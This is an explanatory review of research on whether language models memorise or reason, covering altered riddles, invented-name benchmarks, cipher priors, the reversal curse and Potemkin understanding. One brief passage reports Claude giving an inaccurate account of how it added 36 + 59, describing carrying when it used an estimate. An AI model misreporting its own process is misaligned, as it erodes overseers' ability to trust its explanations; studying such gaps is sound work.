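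The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. People's errors on real riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking the riddle literally.

These scores use a lenient scheme that accepts any logically valid answer. An answer that the horse was named Sunday and left on a Monday would get credit, because nothing in the altered version rules it out. Under a stricter scheme, people's score on real riddles fell to 36.7%, but the contrast between people and models remained.

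#### When a memorised riddle gets in the way

The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each real riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, and its accuracy.

| | Riddles recalled | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
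| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. For a model with average scores, that would raise accuracy on the originals from 85% to about 89% and lower accuracy on the altered versions from 50% to about 43%. General ability is an unlikely explanation, because a stronger model should do better on both.

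This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a memorised pattern can override the question asked. It does not show which pattern, because the grading put two kinds of answer in the same category. A model that answers "the horse is called Sunday" has probably recalled the old riddle, while one that makes up a new trick is following a template for riddles in general.

A model that has memorised a riddle does not always get an altered version wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered ones right and Claude only 34.6%. Gemini may have had the same memory of the originals but checked whether it fitted the altered versions.

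Questions in this style nearly always contain a trick, so expecting one is arguably reasonable. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. The comparison with people is less convincing than it looks because the researchers left out answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to resist. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart.

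#### Results with reasoning switched on

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the riddle responses used a thinking mode. They switched it off for Qwen because its long responses kept timing out, and ran the other eight models on default settings. Without extended reasoning, and with only a one-sentence explanation allowed by the prompt, the models had almost no room to notice and correct a false start.

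Reasoning lowered the share of old answers in Liu's maths test, so it would probably help with riddles too. The consistency test by Kelly and colleagues also supports this. It includes altered puzzles, and few of the models' errors came from solving the familiar version instead. Those models are also newer, so reasoning may explain only part of the result. Running the 30 pairs on one model, with reasoning on and off, would show how much difference reasoning makes.

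### Replacing every name in an article

The altered riddles keep nearly all of the words that might trigger a memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) removed such words instead. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, but otherwise kept the sentences and the reasoning the same.

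The altered text has to stay coherent. If an article mentions 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers also have to add up, and events have to stay in order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people then spent about 200 hours checking them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction. The benchmark has 12 questions for each article and ten invented versions of every question.

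On reasoning questions where changing the names and numbers also changed the answer, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop on any one kind of question was 15.7 points, for a small open model. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across the whole benchmark, so its error rate rose by more than three-quarters.

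If the models were recalling facts instead of reasoning, their wrong answers should often match the real article. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real-world answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models but that direct recall is not the main reason.

Part of the help may come before any reasoning starts. Accuracy also fell on questions that only required the model to find something stated in the text, and the drop was significant for six of the nine models. GPT-OSS 120B lost 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on the reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may be harder to keep track of. If so, much of the drop would appear even in a model that always worked from the text.

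More reasoning did not remove the effect. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the gap between real and invented articles was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, and the changes in the gap were not significant. Liu's models, however, improved when they could reason. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model reject an old answer but does less to make up for unfamiliar material.

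Riddles and articles probably give such different results because an altered riddle is still similar enough to the original to trigger the old answer, whereas an article about an invented space programme resembles nothing the model has memorised. Tighidet and colleagues also tested partly altered articles, which mixed real and invented names. Accuracy fell as the share of invented names rose to about half, then partly recovered as invented names replaced the rest. Memorised information seems to do the most harm when a text still resembles the original but has changed too much for that information to be correct.

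### Asking what would have happened

All these tests tell the model what has changed. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that a real "what if" question also requires working out something hidden. They tested this with short computer programs. One of their samples picks a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8 and takes an input x:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, the program returns x + r.
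- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned if x had been 10? Multiplying 20 by 5 or more gives at least 100, so the program must have added r to 20, and r must be 3. With x at 10, the result would have been 3 − 10 = −7. In an easier version, r is given as 3, so only the last step remains.

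Accuracy fell by 25% to 40% when models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet had to infer a hidden number. Memorised answers cannot have caused the drop, because the researchers had generated both versions from scratch. Most errors came at the first step, working backwards from the result. So a model can fail a "what if" question because it is bad at a particular kind of reasoning, even when it has no memorised answer to interfere.

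Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen models on programs with simple if-else conditions. Training the models to copy a stronger model's worked solutions raised scores on similar programs by about 40% but lowered them on unfamiliar programs, such as those with loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct results, raised accuracy on unfamiliar programs to between 1.5 and 2 times its original level and also helped with word problems. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models something broader than the narrow procedure they learned by copying, even though both methods used the same problems. Whether a model memorises or generalises may therefore depend as much on its training as on its architecture.

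Most real "what if" questions have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them from sources such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and the *xkcd What If* series. A typical question is what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded each answer by breaking it into causal links and counting how many the text properly supported. It also marked the whole answer against a list of requirements for that question. The final score is the average of the two.

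GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and without scores for human writers it is hard to tell whether 64.6 is poor. The grader comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, but its scores followed human judgements fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between people.

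If models relied on memory, their answers should tend to revert to real-world facts, for example by mentioning an app that needs a smartphone when the premise rules out smartphones. Wang and colleagues looked at answers that scored below 60 and found that 14.5% of GPT-5.5's departed from the premise to some degree, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common for every model, at 49% to 70%. An answer could have both faults.

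### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is a stronger test of Chollet's early account than an altered one, because it has no published answer to recall, while the model may remember the original of an altered problem. If a model can only fetch stored programs, it should fail when none of them fits.

Chollet's own puzzles no longer support that prediction. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games have to discover the rules by trying things out, so remembered solutions are a poor explanation for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. Practice on similar games could still explain it, since a developer could generate thousands of them for training.

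The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain by practice. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

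In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = a × d − b × c

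permanent = a × d + b × c

Larger tables have longer formulas, but a shortcut for the determinant keeps the number of additions and multiplications manageable. The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

No model could have recalled these proofs from its training text, because nobody had written them. The training text is also unlikely to have contained a template for a whole proof. If filling in the gaps of a known argument had been enough, mathematicians would probably have done it at some point in more than 40 years.

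The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is less certain. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted it after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, though the agents still had to turn it into a complete proof.

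The model may have produced the proofs using a large stock of narrow procedures. Each step in a long proof may be a move that the model has seen in other proofs. Proof-checking software makes this more plausible, because a system can try many combinations of moves and discard the ones that fail. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they had about 100 years of combined running time in which to do this.

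Search can't replace good judgement, however. In a proof with 100 steps and ten possible moves at each one, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, far too rarely for extra agents to help. An agent that chose the right move 95% of the time would succeed about once in 170 attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), so a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. A model that finds a proof this way must therefore already be very good at choosing the next step in an argument nobody has made before. It might do so by tracking the structure of the problem or by recognising that the situation resembles others. The finished proof looks the same in both cases, so finding out how the network combines steps it has learned requires examining its internals.

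These proofs fit Chollet's later position better than his earlier one, since mathematics is a field that models know well and in which software can check the answers. Laboratories announce the problems that their systems solve but not the ones they fail on, so we can't tell from the proofs how often a model succeeds with a new problem.

A new result can also come from an old method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine explained in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody had published the new curves, so they cannot have come from a stored answer. But a system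 that had learned Elkies's technique and nothing more general could have found them with enough computing power.

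## When a likely answer displaces the correct one

A model that has memorised a riddle may give the old answer to an altered version. A model can also get a problem wrong that it has never seen in any version, simply because the correct answer is an unusual word or number. This happens because a system trained to predict text favours common strings over rare ones.

### Why a common answer is easier to produce

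A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of one, "infidel" becomes "jogjefm", and moving every letter back one place recovers it. Only one answer is right, so how common the word is should make no difference.

It makes a difference to a language model, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of autoregression* (2024), because the model looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

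P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate answer explains the ciphertext. The second is the prior, the probability of that answer before the model considers the ciphertext. If a model computed the likelihood perfectly, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero and the prior would have no effect. But neural networks seldom produce probabilities of exactly zero, so some wrong answers keep a nonzero likelihood, and a large prior can make one of them more probable than the right answer.

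Suppose a model gives "jogjefm" a likelihood of 0.9 if the answer is "infidel" and 0.04 if it is "infield", which has the same letters in a different order. If the two words were equally common, "infidel" would get 96% of the probability split between them. If "infield" is 30 times as common, it scores 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 against 0.9 for "infidel", so "infidel" gets only 43%, even though the model decodes just as well.

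This bias is sensible for predicting text, just as a person reading a smudged word guesses a common one and is usually right. The bias is harmful only when the input already determines the answer.

McCoy and colleagues made two further predictions from the same formula. Rare tasks should be harder than common ones, because less training on a task makes the model's estimate of the likelihood noisier. The rarity of the input should matter less, because networks usually generalise to new inputs that resemble old ones. The exception should be tasks that require a memorised answer, such as giving a public figure's birthday.

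### GPT-4's errors on ciphers and counting

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 tasks with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

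Scrambled sentences might be harder for other reasons, so the errors are better evidence than the scores. The researchers took likely sentences and changed one word to a rarer one that was still grammatical. Given the enciphered version of "their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". For such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

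The prior can also make a model look better than it is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. Counting to 30 includes counting to 29, so a model that counted accurately would do about equally well on both. A model that tended to answer "30" for any list of about that length would produce this pattern, so the 97% is not evidence of accurate counting.

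GPT-4 scored at least 50% with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones on the internet, and below 3% with every other shift. A preference for common sentences cannot explain this difference, because the choice of shift does not change how likely the original sentence is. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4 having few training examples of the rarer shifts. The pattern looks much like the narrow procedures that GPT-4 seemed to use for adding in different bases. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned something more general.

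The researchers used simple prompts and claimed only that some problems are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do them.

### Reasoning models and later tests

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model was much better than earlier ones at rare tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, on which it scored 99.9%.

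A score that high could hide a remaining difficulty, so the researchers also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning. o1 scored about the same on acronyms made from first letters and from second letters, but used far more tokens when working with second letters. Its accuracy also differed again on harder questions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

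McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior might persist after training in reasoning. It could affect each step as the model writes it, or the model might consider several lines of reasoning and prefer the one that ends in a more plausible answer. In the second case, extra reasoning could even strengthen the bias.

Later studies found similar effects in other models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), models decoded English words better than nonsense strings and were less accurate on the third character than on the first. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed steady across characters only for English words with a shift of three, the shift Julius Caesar used, which suggests that it had memorised some of those words with their encoded forms.

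*Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models prompts that set out a general strategy for the task, and these helped most with uncommon shifts. The prompts may have led models to wrap the alphabet round from z to a. They also improved some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at low effort. But with a shift of ten, they helped Llama 3.1 405B and hurt GPT-4o.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured a prior more directly. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would spread its probability evenly over all 26 shifts, including zero. Each model clearly favoured certain shifts, and the favoured shifts differed between models. The researchers treat this prior as a summary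 of behaviour and do not claim that the network stores it.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Models this strong would probably decode short ciphers almost perfectly, so a useful test would need to use longer texts or compare how much reasoning the models use, as with o1.

### Llama 3 decodes the letters and writes another word

These scores do not show whether a model that gives a likely but wrong answer had worked out the right one. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where this had happened. They prompted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to decode a word one letter at a time before writing the whole word.

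Given "jogjefm", Llama 3 correctly listed the decoded letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then wrote "infield". The error came after the decoding, when the model put the letters together into a word. The first token of "infidel" is "inf", but the model chose the more common token "in" and continued with "field".

The researchers also studied two other tasks, counting the letters in a list and joining the first letters of several words into an acronym. To improve performance, they tried adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for ciphers. They also tried fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, either across the whole network or in a single layer.

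| Accuracy | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, whole network | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction made a large difference to counting and acronyms, but its effect on the cipher was small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning a single layer worked well on all three tasks, although reporting only the best layer makes the method look slightly better than it is.

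An instruction does not contain the number of letters in a list, so the original network must already have had information about the length that it was not using. That information may have been approximate. Llama 3's correct counts were mostly multiples of ten, and a model that rounded every length to the nearest ten would be right about 10% of the time, close to the 11.5% in the table. If the information were accurate to within one letter and the model stopped rounding, choosing at random among three numbers would make it right about 33% of the time. The actual 49.2% suggests the information was more precise than that, but that accuracy is still well short of reliable counting.

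#### Why the test answers were new

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes the weights and might teach the model the task. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding every test answer from the training set. Otherwise, a model could see several 43-letter lists in training, learn to link some feature of them with "43", and then do well on other 43-letter lists even if the original network had no representation of that length.

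Probes did well when the researchers split the questions at random, but scored almost 0% when tested on answers that were not in the training data. Apparently the probes had learned the task themselves, or learned to choose among the answers they were trained on. The same problem could affect other studies that use a successful probe as evidence of what a model knows.

Even when the test answers are new, a model may have learned the task during fine-tuning. A model that had never seen an acronym could learn from a few thousand examples to join first letters, and would then succeed with new words. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 on two tasks where every correct answer is rare: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. The improvement was much smaller, as expected if fine-tuning mainly weakens the prior. But multiplication may also be harder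 to learn from a few thousand examples, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement was new learning.

The pattern of errors supports their interpretation. Before fine-tuning, counting accuracy jumped at multiples of ten. Afterwards the jumps disappeared, and accuracy fell as the lists grew longer.

#### Locating the prior in the network

To find where the prior acts, the researchers first asked Llama 3 to guess an answer without the ciphertext, and used its guesses to rank possible words by prior probability. They then gave it real ciphers and used the logit lens to rank the answers at each layer. The two rankings were correlated on nearly every question in some layers, but on almost none in most of the others.

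Weakening the prior directly did not work, however. One attempt used a direction in the network's activity that other researchers had found to control whether a model relies on its context or its prior knowledge. Accuracy fell to 9.5% in counting and 3.9% in acronyms. A single adjustment therefore probably cannot weaken the prior.

These results weaken Chollet's argument from prompting, as do the failed prompts that Yang and colleagues repaired, because the model had much of the necessary information before anyone found a prompt that worked. But they don't clearly show that the model follows internal structure. That structure has to cause the answer as well as track the relevant variables, and when Llama 3 wrote "infield", the letters it had decoded did not determine what it wrote.

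### Excusing a failure as mere performance

Llama 3's mistake resembles a slip of the tongue, in which a person knows the right word but says another. Whether researchers should excuse models' failures as slips of this kind is disputed.

The case against excusing them is an argument from fragility. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), for example, concludes from models' failures on adversarial questions, and from studies of their internals, that they lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the general form of the argument:

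1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

They compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning, but point out that it works only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

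People also make systematic mistakes on tasks they have the ability to do. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues think that models make some of their mistakes on altered riddles for a similar reason, because they produce a learned answer too quickly.

#### Fair tests for different kinds of mind

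In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrowed a solution from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

Firestone applied the same approach to image-recognition networks. Some of these networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it looks because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the network more often than chance.

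A lack of examples or too little computation can lower a language model's performance. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. With few repetitions, it answered that "jars" had been too big to fit in some jars, and with more it correctly chose "glow sticks".

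*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that distinguishing competence from performance is useful for people but not for current language models. People struggle with deeply nested sentences because their working memory is limited, and they can do better with more time. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. This is a fair objection to anyone who attributes models' errors to similar limits without evidence. But extra computation does affect models' results on many other tasks, and examples in the prompt changed their results on nested sentences. The distinction can therefore apply to models, though their constraints differ from human ones.

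*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers often ignore people's grammatical slips but expect almost perfect accuracy from a model. Excusing only people's slips would be a double standard. Researchers could either excuse slips by both people and models or count them all as errors, provided the test conditions match.

### When the excuse runs out

If every failure had an excuse, no test could show that a model lacked an ability. A small calculation shows what goes wrong. The odds that a model has an ability change after a failure as follows:

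new odds = old odds × P(failure | ability) / P(failure | no ability)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability being tested. A model with the ability fails the test 10% of the time, and one without it fails 90% of the time. A failure then reduces the probability that the model has the ability to 10%. Now suppose the test contains an obstacle, such as a very rare answer, that raises the failure rate of a model with the ability to 80% and leaves the other rate at 90%. The same failure reduces the probability only to 47%, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the researchers then remove the obstacle and the model fails again, the probability drops to 9%.

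A model's successes can count as evidence that it has an ability only if some failures would count as evidence against it. If a model with the ability would fail every test as often as one without it, the two would also pass equally often. The ratio would then always be 1, and neither successes nor failures would help show whether a model has the ability.

Firestone gives two examples of failures that are hard to blame on the test. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. In the other example, nine image-recognition networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network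 was still not significantly above chance after a million. The networks and the people had the same two possible answers, so the choice of labels could not explain the difference. A better test might still reveal the ability in either case, but few plausible obstacles remained.

An excuse is also more convincing if it predicts which questions a model will get wrong. The prior does, since it predicts "changed" in place of "chanted" and correct counts at multiples of ten. The excuse that models see tokens rather than separate letters is a poor explanation for the errors on ciphers, because McCoy and colleagues gave their models a spelling test and found that the models reliably identified the letters in their tokens.

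Millière and Rathkopf add that an obstacle excuses a failure only if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. They think the most direct way to check this is to look inside the model, but they warn that researchers can find information there that contributes little to what the model does.

The prior only partly meets this condition. The same preference for common words that turned "infidel" into "infield" presumably helps a model when the correct answer is "infield", so some of GPT-4's 51% on likely sentences may come from the prior rather than from skill at decoding. It would be inconsistent to excuse the failures as interference from the prior but credit the model's skill with all the successes. A fairer measure of that skill would use answers that are equally likely, or subtract what the prior alone would have got right.

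The prior explains Llama 3's cipher results better than its counting results. On the ciphers, the model had written out the correct letters, and after fine-tuning it got more than 99% of the new words right. On counting, the prior can explain why the original model did well on lists of 30 and badly on lists of 29, but not why the fine-tuned model still failed more than a quarter of the time, and more often as the lists grew longer.

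*Representation in large language models* argues that robustness has no fixed threshold, because failure on one set of questions may be irrelevant to a narrow claim about a model's abilities but serious for a broad one. For example, Llama 3's errors on long lists are strong evidence against the claim that it can count, though they are compatible with it having a rough sense of quantity.

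## Whether answers to related questions agree

Someone who has worked out that 36 + 59 is 95 should also say that the sum is odd, that it is more than 90, and that 95 − 59 is 36. If a single internal state produces a model's answers, some of those answers should be predictable from the others. Answers drawn from separately stored patterns need not agree in this way. This test goes further than rewording one problem, because the questions have different answers and only the facts connect them.

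Correct answers agree however the model produced them, so mistakes are better evidence of how it answers. Suppose a model gets each of two related questions right 90% of the time. If it stores the two answers separately and its mistakes are independent, then after a mistake on the first question it has a 10% chance of a mistake on the second. If both answers come from one internal state, and all the mistakes arise in that state, the chance is 100%. For example, if the correct sum is above 90 but the model's internal total is 85, it should give 85 as the sum and also say that the sum is less than 90.

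### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known failure of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. The paraphrases of some facts always began with the name, and those of others with the description. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

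| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A bad prompt probably doesn't explain the failure. For facts that began with the name, the correct name was no more probable after the description than a random name. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better. The training data also included other invented facts in both orders, which should have shown the model that such facts can be reversed.

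GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when the prompt contained it, so the difficulty was in retrieving the fact from the weights rather than in reversing it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the network handles A so that it predicts B, but does not train it to predict A from B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments that separated word order from meaning. Training on facts in both orders almost closed the gap between the two directions.

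The results for real people are less clear. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, it could do so 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, although older Llama models without that training showed the same gap.

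Human recall can also depend on direction. In *Sleep Enforces the Temporal Order in Memory*, people recalled lists of words better forwards than backwards. But in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, people who learned to match pairs of stimuli in one direction also learned the reverse link without training. Nobody seems to have found an asymmetry in humans as complete as GPT-3's.

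Changes to training can reduce the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such changes do inside a model. They trained models to fill in hidden words, which sometimes included the name at the start of a fact. Google's BERT then answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the name at the start.

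In the repaired models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models had probably stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries, though they could not rule out a more complicated link. If they are right, two answers can agree even when they don't share an internal state.

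The reversal curse is strong evidence that those models stored facts as one-way patterns. It is much weaker evidence about how models do addition. The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* can't be worked out from a rule, so even a model with a perfect procedure for carrying digits would have to recall the name.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Concepts are a better test than names because a concept comes with a rule that applies to new cases. GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

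This example comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were only façades. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few consistent ways, so a handful of questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one. If models can misunderstand a concept in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that a model understands it.

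Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

The paper also gives a failure rate of 0.55 for deciding whether something is an example of a concept. On its scale, 1 means doing no better than guessing, which gets half of these questions wrong, so the models got about 27% wrong. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on LessWrong, argues that doubling the error rate inflates the numbers. The scale is defensible because it compares the models with guessing, but it is easy to misread.

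A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because its answers contradict each other. To distinguish these, one study had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Although R1 rarely contradicted itself, it still failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

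Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This is plausible for rhyme but less so for a Shakespearean sonnet, which many people could define but few could write in strict iambic pentameter. The paper gives examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but examples cannot show how large the gap between defining and using a concept would be for people.

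Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also question the comparison with a façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error, so it had some of the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge did not control what it wrote. Queloz and Beckmann think a model's abilities to perform a task, explain it and check it may rest on separate mechanisms. For example, when Claude was asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, it described carrying the 1, but it had actually used a rough estimate and a stored fact.

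But if the mechanisms are separate, success at one task does not show that the model's understanding extends to others. For example, a correct explanation of carrying in addition is then no evidence that the model carries digits when it adds.

### Signals of truth inside a model

Models might have a general internal signal for whether a statement is true, and use it for many kinds of question. If so, a probe should find it however the statement is worded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with ten open models and four sets of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*.

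They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each version of the statements, so a lower score could not simply mean that an old probe had failed to transfer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and they fell about as fast on questions that the model answered correctly.

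Familiarity did not fully explain the scores, because translation lowered them a lot without raising perplexity. Negation neither lowered the scores much nor raised perplexity. Heavy typos may also remove information that any reader would need, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning.

The signal the probes found may not be the one models use to answer. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the probes' scores fell much more steeply for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the smaller ones, but when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether statements were true, the larger models were slightly more robust.

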